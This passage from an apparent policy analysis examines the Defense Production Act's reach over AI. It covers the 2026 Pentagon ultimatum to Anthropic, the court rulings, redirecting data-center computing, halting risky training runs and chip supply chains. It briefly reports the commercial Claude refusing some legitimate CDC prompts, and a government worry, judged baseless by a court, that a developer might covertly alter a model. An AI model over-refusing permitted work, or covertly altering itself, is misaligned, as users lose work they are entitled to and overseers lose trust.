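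The complaint that the government acted too late is more convincing for masks than for vaccines. The health department gave out most of the stockpile's protective equipment within a month of the pandemic's start, and it could have had rated contracts ready, as GAO had suggested in 2008. Most vaccine companies had their ratings months before they could sell anything.

US production of N95s grew from 46 million a month in March 2020 to 281 million by May 2021. Four federally supported projects accounted for just over 50 million of that increase, or about a fifth, and companies financed much of the rest themselves. This could mean that the government used the Defense Production Act too narrowly or that companies didn't need much help, although large federal orders may have given them the confidence to invest.

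Companies that received ratings or money mostly told GAO that the help was useful. Five of six companies with funding for expansion said it let them grow faster, and three said they would not have invested without it. But those answers are about the funding, not the priority ratings. GAO warned that its sample could not represent industry as a whole. The companies in it had all benefited, and their displaced competitors would probably have answered differently.

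Suppliers' order books could settle much of this. They would show when each order arrived, when the supplier first planned to deliver it, and whether that date changed after the order received a rating. If rated orders moved to earlier dates, the ratings did more than relabel existing plans. The orders that moved to later dates would show which customers had to wait longer as a result, and orders that were already late before any rating would show what the government lost by not issuing ratings sooner.

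The vaccine ratings are well suited to such a study because they began on different dates and three of them ended early. Researchers could compare Pfizer's deliveries before and after December 22, 2020, with Moderna's, or see what happened to AstraZeneca's supplies after June 4, 2021. Bown wrote in 2022 that such an analysis would have to wait for detailed data on inputs and outputs. The suppliers should have most of the records, and the Commerce Department could request them under Title VII.

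## The Pentagon's 2026 threat to use the Act against Anthropic

When companies objected to orders during the pandemic, the government tended to give way. It bought Pfizer's first doses without a priority rating and let 3M keep exporting to Canada. In February 2026 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration now calls the Department of War, threatened to use the Act much more forcefully against Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. This is the closest the government is known to have come to issuing a Title I order to an AI developer.

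### Anthropic's two conditions

US defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling by the US District Court for the Northern District of California in Anthropic's later lawsuit. In July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. It had already built a separate version, Claude Gov, for national security customers. The terms of use for the Pentagon were looser than the commercial ones and allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but they always banned mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare".

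In the fall of 2025 the department told Anthropic to accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every department contract for AI services include "any lawful use" language.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a different reason for each condition in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that surveillance law has not kept up with AI. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. On fully autonomous weapons, he argued mainly that current models are too unreliable to select and attack targets without a human. He accepted that such weapons might later prove critical to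 national defense.

Hegseth was mainly concerned with who had the authority to decide. He told Anthropic that its worries were "understandable" but that no vendor would hold "any veto power" over the department.

### The ultimatum

Hegseth met with Amodei on Tuesday, February 24, and gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. that Friday to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would declare the company a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from the department and its contractors, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude anyway.

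Accounts differ on what an order under the Act would have required. According to the California court, which relied on an undisputed description of the meeting, Anthropic would have had to provide its services without the restrictions. Bloomberg Government's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) similarly reported that the military would use the software even if the company did not agree. Both accounts could describe a change to the contract alone.

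But a senior defense official told Axios (*Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards*, 2026) that the idea was to make Anthropic adapt its model to the Pentagon's needs, without any safeguards. That sounds like a demand for a different model. Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026), writing for the law firm Jones Walker, also read the threat as an attempt to make a company redesign its product's "safety architecture". Hegseth may not have settled on either version, since he could make the threat without specifying an order.

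Amodei refused on February 26. He called the two threats "inherently contradictory" because one treated Anthropic as a security risk and the other Claude as essential to national security. He also offered to help the department move to another supplier. The department sent new contract language overnight, but the company told Fortune that the new language made "virtually no progress" on the two conditions (*Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex*, 2026).

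At 3:47 p.m. on Friday, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave departments such as Defense six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain-risk designation and told military contractors to stop all business with the company. Lawfare, a national security law site, reported that the administration had apparently dropped the threat to use the Act.

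Neither man's post mentioned the Act or explained the choice. One likely reason is that the department had alternatives, since OpenAI and xAI had agreed to Pentagon contracts. But Claude was still the only model on the military's classified systems, and a defense official had told Axios that "we need them now". The phase-out met that need without an order. Hegseth announced that Anthropic would keep providing its services for up to six months, which Amodei had already offered to do.

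### Two designations, two rulings

The department designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company had to sue in two courts.

In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's actions on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on August 27. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for publicly criticizing them, and had denied it a fair chance to respond first. She also found that the law behind this designation covers sabotage by an adversary, not an open refusal like Anthropic's. Lin treated the threat to use the Act as evidence against the government, reasoning that officials could not genuinely have feared Anthropic would sabotage its software if they had proposed treating the company as essential to national security a few days earlier.

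On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled 2–1 for the government in the challenge to the other designation, which rests on a 2018 procurement law with a broader definition of risk. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an account on an AI news site, the majority held that the law covers anyone who might manipulate a product so that it stops working as the buyer needs, whatever the motive. Anthropic cannot switch off a model it has delivered, but it shapes each new version through training, and the department would eventually need new versions. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law required deceptive acts, and she warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the department's demands or risk the same label.

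| Law behind the designation | Court | Ruling in 2026 | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal district court, Northern California | For Anthropic, August 27 | Designation set aside |
| Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 | Federal appeals court, Washington, D.C. | For the government, 2–1, September 25 | Designation in force, rehearing request pending |

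On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

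Neither court had to decide what Title I allows. Whether it allows the government's demand depends on whether the government wants priority for a service Anthropic already sells, the same service without Anthropic's conditions, or a model Anthropic does not offer.

### Priority for an existing service

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, writes in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (2026) that the government's power to put its own orders first is well established. He notes that defense agencies regularly use it to buy software and IT services. An agency that wanted only computing time from a cloud company would be asking for much the same thing.

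Anthropic would have trouble arguing that the Act does not cover AI at all. President Biden used Title VII to make AI companies report on their training runs and safety tests, though his order is no longer in force. A defense consultant suggested to Axios that Anthropic could argue Claude Gov is custom software rather than a commercial product. That argument looks weak, because most priority orders are for military goods, such as missiles, that civilians don't buy.

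Priority was never the real dispute, however. The Pentagon already had Claude and wanted to use it in ways its contract did not allow.

### The same service without the conditions

The government would argue that Claude without the two conditions is the same product on different terms. Lin's findings of fact support this. The restrictions were purely contractual, and Anthropic could not technically enforce them or directly see how the department used Claude. The company also offered different terms to different customers already.

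Anthropic would reply that the two limits are part of its terms of service, and that it sells Claude to no one without them. The Commerce Department's rules give this argument some support, because they let a supplier refuse a buyer who will not meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment". Both limits had applied throughout the Pentagon's use of Claude.

But Commerce can override such a refusal while the Defense Department cannot, so Hegseth would have needed the Commerce Secretary or the president to step in. Trump publicly took Hegseth's side three days after the meeting, so Hegseth could probably have gotten this help quickly.

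The government could also use the allocation power, which lets the president distribute services "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary. Rozenshtein thinks this broad wording arguably favors the government, but he quotes Charlie Bullock, who has studied how the Act applies to AI, as saying that neither side's argument is "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein's view carries extra weight because he later filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case.

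An allocation order written to cancel one company's terms would fit badly with Commerce's rule that officials spread the burden fairly among suppliers. It is also unclear whether "conditions" on how a service is distributed can override the seller's limits on its use. Courts have had few chances to decide this because agencies rarely use the allocation power.

On balance, the government has the better argument about terms, as long as Commerce or the president is willing to act. But changing the terms might not have given the Pentagon everything it wanted, because a model can refuse a request that the contract allows. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of the agency's prompts, and Anthropic had to work with the agency and outside partners to fix this.

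### A retrained model

An order to retrain Claude to remove the model's own safeguards would be much harder to defend. If Anthropic refused because it does not offer such a model, and Commerce overrode the refusal, a court would have to decide whether the Act lets the government demand a product a company does not make.

James Baker, a former chief judge of the appeals court for the armed forces, has written that FEMA and the Department of Homeland Security believe it does. Baker disagrees, arguing that if Congress had meant to give the government that power, "it ought to be clearly stated in the law". The Supreme Court's major questions doctrine, under which courts are skeptical when an agency claims vast powers from ambiguous wording, supports his argument. The Court recently used the doctrine to strike down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs.

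The government could reply that Congress wrote the Act to let presidents direct industry, so it clearly authorizes some compulsion. The Act applies to anyone "capable" of performing a contract, and Anthropic clearly can train a model. Rozenshtein adds that the Act's definition of "services" includes developing critical technology. The government could also cite Claude Gov as evidence that Anthropic already builds custom models for national security customers as a service. Anthropic would answer that agreeing to customize a model is very different from being forced to remove safeguards it considers essential.

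The closest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software that would unlock iPhones. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, a general law that fills gaps in court procedure. A federal magistrate judge in New York refused one request because Congress had chosen not to give the government that authority. The Defense Production Act expressly allows the government to compel companies, so the government would have a stronger case, but judges might still hesitate to make a company build something at odds with its own product.

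The General Motors order does little to help the government here. GM had never sold a ventilator, but it was already willing to build them, so nobody had to decide whether the Act could compel it to do so.

An unwilling supplier would be a bigger problem with a model than with a ventilator, because inspectors can test a ventilator against a fairly complete specification. The government told the California court that Anthropic might "preemptively and surreptitiously" alter a future version of Claude. Lin saw no articulable basis for that fear, but an official who shared it could not sensibly order Anthropic to train a new version. Retraining would also be slow, because Anthropic cannot update a deployed model like ordinary software. It would have to train a replacement, which the department and its cloud providers would then test.

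### Free speech

Forcing Anthropic to retrain Claude would raise a First Amendment question that no court has settled. Anthropic could argue that its training decisions are editorial choices, and that removing Claude's safeguards would force the company to express values it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognized that some algorithmic decisions about what users see are protected expression, but several justices doubted how far that principle extends.

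The argument is probably strongest for a chatbot that talks to the public. Few people would see the output of a model on a classified network, so few would take it for Anthropic's own opinion. Software that selects targets also looks more like a machine doing a job than a company expressing a view. Neither designation case settles the question. Anthropic's successful speech claim in California was about its public statements, and Lin did not decide its separate claims that the government had discriminated against the content or viewpoint of its speech.

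A retaliation claim might therefore be more useful against a Title I order. It would not depend on whether training is speech, and a company could raise it even against a simple priority order if officials had issued it as punishment. Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" in the post that cut the company off, and Lin treated his language and Hegseth's as evidence of their motive.

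The Washington court agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety, but found that the department had excluded the company for refusing a contract term. The courts' disagreement could matter a lot if H.R. 7688 passes, because the Washington court would then hear all challenges to actions under the Act.

### The Act as a threat

Rozenshtein argued the day after the ultimatum that Hegseth needed only a threat credible enough to change Anthropic's behavior, not a win in court. FEMA's administrator had made a similar point in March 2020 when he called the unused Act "leverage".

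The threat failed against Anthropic within two days. The other developers' agreements are weak evidence that it worked on them, since xAI had signed its contract for classified work before Hegseth met with Amodei. Anthropic may have been harder to sway than GM and 3M were during the pandemic because those companies were bargaining over quantities, prices and destinations, on which both sides could compromise. Anthropic had already conceded most of what the department wanted, and it regarded the remaining two limits as essential to its purpose.

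The threat also hurt the government by giving Lin evidence against the designation and annoying some of the Act's supporters. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026) reported that Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim warned that using the Act against American companies would "shatter the bipartisan consensus" behind it. Support in the House seems to have suffered little, since the Financial Services Committee approved H.R. 7688 unanimously in April.

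Hegseth never issued an order, so nobody knows whether Anthropic would have obeyed one. Bullock thought the company would most likely comply under protest, to avoid criminal penalties, and immediately ask a court to suspend the order. Courts can sometimes suspend an order within days.

Courts might be less willing to block the government in a real emergency. When the Washington court declined in April to suspend the designation, it gave more weight to the military's need to secure AI technology during an active conflict than to one company's financial losses, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A judge might reason the same way about an order for computing time during a major cyberattack, particularly if the company would be paid for it.

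The September ruling may make the Pentagon less likely to use Title I against its own contractors. If a refusal to accept contract terms can justify exclusion, the department can threaten a company's military business without defending an order under the Act. But excluding a supplier would not give the government computing power. To use a company's accelerators, it would still need a contract, an order or the company's cooperation.

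Officials have kept looking to the Act since then. In June 2026 Trump invoked it to address munitions production bottlenecks and delegated the authority to Hegseth, ExecutiveGov reports. Raw Story's *Hegseth's Pentagon floated stunning intervention to force ousted CEO's return* (2026) cites three people who told The Washington Post that Hegseth and his deputy discussed using the Act in November to pressure the chip designer Nvidia into restoring Jensen Huang as chief executive. The Act does not let the president choose a company's executives, but The Jerusalem Post's *Pete Hegseth, officials weighed using emergency law to reinstate Nvidia's Huang* notes that an administration official told The Washington Post it could force Nvidia to shift production. A production order would be much closer to what Title I allows, even if officials wanted it mainly as leverage over who runs the company.

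## Redirecting data centers that already exist

In an AI emergency, the government might want computing power that others are already using. The amount it needed and the legal authority it used would depend on the task.

Suppose officials want outside experts to test a model that has behaved alarmingly. The testers would need the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it responds) and accelerators cut off from the internet. A few thousand accelerators might be enough, but they would have to be in one secure place. An order for computing time would not include the weights, so officials would have to get those from the developer separately.

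If attackers were exploiting flaws in widely used software, the government might want to run thousands of copies of an AI model that finds and fixes such flaws. The copies can work independently, so the accelerators running them could be at many sites. Systems that defend the networks of banks or power companies might need fewer accelerators at once, but they would have to run for as long as the attacks lasted.

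Officials might also want to stop a company from using its accelerators for a training run they considered too dangerous. Title I is much less suited to that, because the government would have no use for the accelerators itself.

### Three kinds of owner

A priority order would normally be enough for a cloud company that rents out accelerators, because the company already sells the service. James Baker's *A DPA for the 21st Century* (2021) suggested that the government could use Title I this way to get priority access to cloud computing, either generally or in a crisis.

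Section 101(a) probably covers new orders as well as contracts that a company has already signed. Baker raises the possibility that its priority for "performance under contracts or orders" applies only to signed contracts, but the same sentence lets the president require "acceptance", and the Commerce rules clearly require suppliers to accept new orders. An agency with an existing cloud contract would avoid the problem altogether.

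A developer that runs its own data center is harder to compel, because suppliers may refuse orders for items they keep for their own use, and the developer could cite that ground. The Bureau of Industry and Security removed the definition of "item" in 2024, so it is no longer clear whether processing time counts as one. But the rule in the Code of Federal Regulations covers items "produced, acquired, or provided" for the supplier's own use, and the word "provided" suggests that services count. A developer that has never rented out its accelerators would therefore have a reasonable case for refusing.

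But a developer that sells access to its models could not refuse an order for that access on this ground. Rozenshtein describes such an order to Anthropic as moving the government to the front of the queue for the product everyone else gets. If the order were large enough, the developer might have to move accelerators from training to serving the government's requests. An agency that wanted to patch software could therefore use part of a developer's data center without ordering accelerators.

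This would not help an agency that wanted to run its own software, or another company's model, on the developer's accelerators. In that case, Commerce would have to direct the developer to accept the priority order, or issue an allocation order that diverted the data center from training to defense.

Allocation orders are for cases where priority orders fall short, so officials would have to explain why they could not rent the accelerators from cloud companies instead. They could justify an allocation order if they needed more capacity than those companies had, or a type of chip that only the developer owned.

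When a developer rents its computing power, the agency can send a priority order to the cloud company that owns the AI chips. The developer is then an unrated customer, and the cloud company must take capacity from the developer if it cannot otherwise fill the order on time. But some landlords supply only the building, electricity and cooling, while the developer owns the chips. These landlords have no computing time to sell, so the order would have to go to the developer.

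| Who owns the accelerators | What the agency wants | Order needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud company, whoever rents them | Computing time | Priority order to the cloud company |
| Developer, in its own or a rented building | Use of a model the developer sells | Priority order to the developer |
| Developer that has never rented them out | The accelerators, for other software | Priority order that Commerce directs the developer to accept, or an allocation order |

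In a civilian emergency, Homeland Security would have to approve the program that any of these orders supported. For an allocation order, Commerce would also have to prepare a plan.

### Rationing computing time across the country

A plan to divide the country's rented accelerators among hospitals, utilities and AI developers would require the findings of scarcity and hardship in section 101(b). A president acting directly might be able to avoid this requirement by arguing that computing time is a service, not a "material".

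The U.S. Code's *Definitions* section weakens that argument because the Act's "materials" include products and any "services ancillary to the use of" them. An accelerator is a product, and renting it out over a network is arguably a service ancillary to its use. The president could reply that an ancillary service means something like maintenance, whereas cloud customers buy the computing itself. Either reading is possible, but a president who skipped the findings would give opponents an easy reason to sue.

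If Commerce ran the scheme, the secretary would have to make the findings in writing and send them through two White House advisers for the president's approval. The department could then bind a class of companies by publishing the order in the Federal Register. For example, it could require every company with more than 10,000 accelerators to reserve a tenth of them. That would fit the rule on sharing the burden fairly, and much better than an order to one company.

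The Code of Federal Regulations' *Allocation Actions* also bars Commerce from using allocation orders to ration services "at the retail level". This probably protects people who pay for a chatbot subscription, but it is less clear whether it protects a small business that rents ten accelerators with a credit card.

### From acceptance to the first job

A provider that accepts an order still has to make the accelerators usable. The closest example from the pandemic is the COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium, a voluntary group of government agencies, companies and universities that gave researchers free time on their computers. According to the National Science and Technology Council's *National Strategic Computing Reserve* (2021), the group set up a framework for sharing computers within its first week, partly by using the National Science Foundation's existing system for reviewing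 proposals. But the report concluded that making the computers available to researchers took "substantial time and effort".

The provider would first choose a cluster, a group of accelerators connected by a fast internal network. A job that splits one large model across thousands of accelerators needs them all in the same cluster. An agency running many separate copies of a smaller model could use idle accelerators at several sites, so the provider would disrupt fewer customers.

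The provider would then save and stop the jobs already running there. Training programs regularly save a checkpoint, a copy of everything they need to resume later. With a common training method, a checkpoint takes about 14 bytes per parameter, so a trillion-parameter model needs about 14 terabytes. If the provider stopped a run on 20,000 accelerators half an hour after its last checkpoint, the customer would lose 10,000 accelerator-hours of work. Saving a new checkpoint first would limit the loss to little more than the time the job was suspended.

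The agency's own data may take much longer to move. A petabyte is 8 × 10¹⁵ bits, so over a connection of 100 gigabits a second the transfer would take:

8 × 10¹⁵ bits ÷ 10¹¹ bits per second = 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours

If the connection ran at half that speed in practice, the transfer would take almost two days. Model weights are much smaller. A trillion parameters at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which the connection could move in under three minutes at full speed. An agency that wanted to run an existing model could therefore start much sooner than one that needed to analyze a huge archive of network records.

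Security checks could take longer than the transfer. The provider would have to erase the previous customer's data, create accounts for the agency's staff, and make sure other customers could not reach the machines. It might also have to disconnect a section of the data center from outside networks and control who could enter if the machines were used to test a dangerous model. If the work were classified, the provider's technicians might need clearances.

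The agency's software also has to match the chips. Programs written for Nvidia's chips often need changes to run on Google's or Amazon's. Engineers might need only hours to move a popular model that already has versions for both kinds of chip, but weeks to move custom software. The agency would usually do better to pick a provider with compatible chips, even if another provider had more chips available.

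A provider must reject a delivery date it cannot meet, so an agency that demanded all of a provider's accelerators on the first day might be offered all of them on the fourth. The agency could get some sooner by ordering 2,000 for the first day and the rest for the fourth.

### A 30-day order for 20,000 accelerators

Suppose a cloud company has 100,000 accelerators. Of these, 5,000 are idle, 10,000 are rented at a discount on terms that let the company take them back at short notice, and 85,000 are reserved by other customers. An agency places a DO order for 20,000 accelerators for 30 days.

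20,000 accelerators × 24 hours × 30 days = 14.4 million accelerator-hours

Prices vary with the type of chip and the length of the contract. At an assumed $4 an hour, the order would cost $57.6 million, and each additional dollar per hour would add $14.4 million. Even at $8 an hour, the total would be less than a quarter of the $489.4 million the government agreed to pay General Motors for ventilators.

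The order takes 20% of the company's accelerators, but the company can fill most of it without breaking reservations:

| Where the accelerators come from | Number | Effect on other customers |
|---|---|---|
| Idle | 5,000 | None |
| Discounted rentals the company can take back | 10,000 | Customers lose capacity they knew they might lose |
| Reserved by other customers | 5,000 | Customers lose about 6% of all reserved capacity |

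If the company had a million accelerators, the same order would take only 2% of them and might not need any reserved capacity. An agency could therefore cause much less disruption by placing the order with a very large provider or dividing it among several.

The sequence of steps also affects the cost. If 20,000 accelerators sat idle during a 22-hour data transfer, the agency would waste about $1.8 million of computing time. It could avoid most of that waste by copying the data before the provider stopped the old jobs.

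### Filling a data center to stop a training run

A large enough order could displace a training run as well as ordinary customers. Officials might be tempted to use such an order to halt a run they considered dangerous, because Title I has no procedure for declaring a model unsafe.

There is a good argument that this would be lawful if the government really needed the computing power. Priority orders are meant to displace other work, and agencies do not have to spread them among suppliers. If several data centers could do the work, officials could choose the one that housed the training run they were worried about.

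The main objection is that a priority order allows the agency to obtain computing power but not to forbid other uses of it. The rules do not let the agency choose which unrated work the supplier delays. If the training run is using 60,000 of the cloud company's 100,000 accelerators, the company could fill the order for 20,000 from the other 40,000, and the run would continue.

The agency might have to order more than 40,000 accelerators to take even one from the run. To be sure of stopping the run, it might have to order nearly all 100,000, because the developer could continue more slowly with the accelerators it had left. At $4 an hour each, 100,000 accelerators would cost $288 million for 30 days. The agency would also need work for all of them, or at least a credible reason to hold them ready.

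An agency that rented accelerators and left them idle would have trouble explaining how the order promoted national defense. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research center at George Mason University, points out that the Act's declaration of policy directs defense agencies to "ensure the adequacy of productive capacity and supply". Leaving rented capacity unused does not fit that purpose. Judges might also look at what officials had said about the company, as the California court did in Anthropic's case.

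An allocation order comes closer to a power to forbid. The Commerce rules let the department "prohibit the use of selected materials, services, or facilities", which could cover the use of a particular cluster for training. But allocation orders are meant for shortages, and a training run can be dangerous even when there is no shortage of accelerators.

The president could try to avoid that restriction by acting directly under the Act's allocation clause. Baker calls the clause's language "broad, if not breathtaking" and suggests that its breadth may make presidents hesitate to use it. But allocating something normally means dividing it among uses. Moving a cluster from training to cyberdefense is an allocation, while ordering the owner to switch it off because the model is dangerous looks more like a safety regulation. Title I therefore probably allows an order that displaces a training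 run to make room for work the government needs, but not one whose only purpose is to stop the run.

Baker expects companies to challenge new uses of the Act on grounds including free speech, due process and property rights. A company might even argue that the allocation power has lapsed through disuse, though that argument is weaker since FEMA used the power in its 2020 order on exports of protective equipment.

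Even a lawful order might not stop the training run for long. At 100 gigabits a second, a developer could copy a 14-terabyte checkpoint to another site in about 19 minutes. It could then resume training if it had enough suitable accelerators there or could rent them from another provider. If the other site were abroad and belonged to a foreign company, Title I would not apply to it, and the government would need another legal authority, such as export controls, to stop the transfer.

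Finding a replacement cluster would be much harder than copying the files. The developer would need tens of thousands of similar accelerators on one fast network, and in a shortage other customers might already have reserved them. Without a replacement, the developer would have to wait out the 30 days and resume from the checkpoint. A month's delay could still be useful if officials used it to test the model or to get a court order against further training.

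Cutting a data center's grid power might not stop a training run, because the data center could switch to its own generators. If it lost power completely, it would also stop serving any hospital or bank that used it. In October 2026 a US emergency order authorized a power distributor to move "large-load customers" to back-up power if needed (Combs, 2026, *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres*), but the order was meant to prevent blackouts, not to control AI.

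### Hospitals, banks and other displaced users

Hospitals and banks run many of their basic systems, such as patient records and payments, on ordinary processors, which an order for accelerators would not affect. But the order could interrupt AI services that read medical scans, transcribe doctors' notes or detect fraud. Many hospitals buy these services from software companies that rent accelerators from someone else, so a hospital might not know that it depended on a particular data center until the service slowed or stopped.

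The provider would normally decide which unrated customers to delay. It might protect hospitals because an interruption could harm patients, but it would also have a commercial reason to protect its largest customers. Startups and universities would be more likely to face delays, especially if they rented discounted capacity that the provider could take back.

Redirecting computers can displace other work even when everyone takes part voluntarily. By October 2021 the computing consortium had 43 members and had supported more than 100 projects. But the National Science and Technology Council found that moving computers and staff to pandemic research had delayed other scientific work, and that running the group had added significantly to its staff's workload. The council did not estimate how much research was delayed.

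Officials could reduce the harm by asking providers which services an order would affect before placing it. They could also give priority ratings to essential medical or banking services to protect critical infrastructure. Under Commerce's 2024 amendments, a company seeking support for such a program can ask FEMA to make the necessary determination. Once the hospital's computing time had a DO rating, a new DO order could not delay it, but a DX order could. If officials gave out too many ratings, however, they would recreate the problem vaccine makers had when all their orders had the same priority.

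Section 707 would protect the provider from displaced customers' claims for damages, but Baker thinks it covers only broken contracts, not torts (civil wrongs such as negligence). If he is right, a patient harmed by the sudden loss of a diagnostic service might still be able to sue the cloud company. The section's text, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Liability for compliance with invalid regulations*, is broad enough to support the opposite view because it covers "any act or failure to act" and makes no exception for torts.

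Uncertainty about liability can slow a response even if no one sues. Baker reports signs that some companies waited to enter the market for protective equipment in 2020 until Congress expressly gave respirators liability protection. A cloud company with hospital customers might ask for written assurances before it moved their work. Officials could save time by listing in the order the medical services that the provider did not need to displace, though only a directive could make that list binding.

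### Proposals for emergency computing power

The National Science and Technology Council wanted to turn the consortium into a permanent National Strategic Computing Reserve. Its blueprint called for a program office, rules for activating the reserve, advance agreements with providers, and regular exercises. These would fix some of the consortium's main weaknesses. For example, because it had no formal agreements, the consortium could support only research that could be published openly. The council judged this inadequate for cybersecurity and for protecting critical infrastructure, two of the most likely uses in an AI emergency.

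One question in the White House's request for public comments on the idea was how providers could opt in or out of particular requests. A reserve that let them choose would attract more members, but it could not make a reluctant company give up capacity it wanted for its own training run. A rated contract signed in advance would be more reliable, because the price, security checks and technical details would already be settled and the government could still insist on priority.

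Baker proposes settling what the Act allows before anyone needs to use it. He recommends that the executive branch consult the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel on the allocation power, and that Congress give more guidance on its scope. He also wants officials to explain their plans to companies, which he thinks would resolve many objections. He would use allocation only in real emergencies, such as a war or another country's sudden breakthrough in AI. Advance agreement on the legal limits would be especially useful for a developer's private data center, where the current rules are most open to dispute.

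The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator (2024) proposed using the Act to buy graphics processors for a public cloud, ahead of other buyers and with money from the fund that pays for Title III projects. In an emergency, the government could use its own cloud without displacing private customers. But it would displace other buyers when it bought the chips, and it would have to pay for them between emergencies. If researchers used the machines in normal times, they would lose access in a crisis, as happened with the consortium.

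H.R. 7688 would make a more modest change. According to the Congressional Research Service, it would require agencies to develop a "consistent and unified Federal priorities and allocations system". That could help an agency that needed both computing time, which falls under Commerce's rules, and electricity, which falls under the Energy Department's.

Critics worry more about giving the president broad control over AI companies than about paid orders for computing time. The Mercatus Center argues that parts of President Biden's 2023 order on AI exceeded the president's authority under the Act, even though that order only required companies to report information. Rozenshtein thinks Congress should set the rules for military AI instead of leaving them to a Cold War production law.

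These objections are strongest against using Title I to stop a training run. Congress could give an agency the power to halt dangerous training directly, with a standard of proof and a right to appeal. That would be more honest than renting a data center to keep its owner from using it, and it would let the government forbid the developer from moving the run to another site.

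## Redirecting new chips and power equipment

A government that needed more accelerators than existing data centers could spare would have to buy new ones. A priority order might secure finished servers within weeks, but it would do much less to increase production, because most of the factories are abroad and already have more orders than they can fill.

### From chip design to data center

Nvidia, the leading designer of accelerators, is an American company that relies on other companies' factories. TSMC of Taiwan makes and packages the processors for Nvidia's newest systems, according to NVIDIA (2026). Packaging joins a processor to its memory chips on a substrate, a small board that carries power and signals. Other companies test the finished packages and build them into servers.

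Nvidia has suppliers in Taiwan, China, South Korea, Vietnam and the United States. In the company's *How the World's Most Advanced AI Infrastructure Supply Chain Invents the Future* (2026), operations chief Deb Shoquist describes a cable assembly from Vietnam with 1,500 small cables. The supplier built more than 100 automated production lines for this part. As with the ventilators, a shortage of one such part could hold up a whole system.

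| Stage | Leading companies | Home countries | Where a US rating binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design and sale | Nvidia | United States | Fully |
| Wafers | TSMC | Taiwan | Only at its plants in Arizona |
| Memory | Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron | South Korea, United States | Micron, though much of its production is abroad |
| Substrates | Kinsus, Unimicron, Samsung Electro-Mechanics | Taiwan, South Korea | Not at the foreign factories |
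| Packaging and testing | TSMC, SPIL, KYEC, Amkor | Taiwan, United States | Amkor, though most of its plants are in Asia |
| Server assembly | Foxconn, Wistron, Dell, Supermicro | Taiwan, United States | US companies and plants in the US |

A wafer made in Arizona may still have to go to Taiwan for packaging, so having an American factory for one stage of production does not put the whole supply chain under Title I.

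### How far an order to Nvidia would reach

Nvidia could not easily refuse a priority order for accelerators because it already sells them. A company that designs chips only for its own data centers could cite the exemption for items it makes for its own use.

An order to Nvidia would also have some effect abroad, because Nvidia has bought so much foreign capacity in advance. *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity* (Uko, 2026) reports that the company has reserved capacity at nearly every stage of its supply chain. Suppose those reservations produce 100,000 accelerators a month. If an agency orders 20,000, Nvidia can send it the first 20,000 and make other customers wait, without TSMC having to change anything.

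If the agency wanted 120,000 a month, Nvidia would need TSMC to take capacity from another customer, and a US rating could not make TSMC do that. The US government might order another American chip designer to give up its production slots in Taiwan. But TSMC would still have to agree to give those slots to Nvidia, and the new wafers would take months to make.

The United States also has security-of-supply arrangements with many allies, which are non-binding agreements between defense ministries to help each other's urgent defense orders get priority. South Korea signed one in 2023, which could help with memory chips, but Taiwan was not a partner as of 2025. These arrangements would also be harder to use for a civilian emergency, such as an attack on hospitals, because they are written for defense orders. For wafers, Washington would probably have to negotiate directly with Taiwan's government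 and TSMC, much as it needed China's approval to import 3M's respirators.

### Diverting finished servers

Waiting times for AI servers vary widely. In *What Nvidia's Massive Supply-Demand Gap Says About AI Mania* (Martin, 2026), a dealer said Dell and other makers were quoting 12 to 16 weeks, while Supermicro, which keeps some models in stock, could ship in about two weeks. An employee at another dealer said some customers might wait eight to 12 months.

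An agency in a hurry would therefore do best to find servers that are already in the United States. It could place a priority order with the server maker, which might have to answer within six hours. Trucks could then deliver the servers within days. The agency would still need a data center with enough power, cooling and network equipment to run them.

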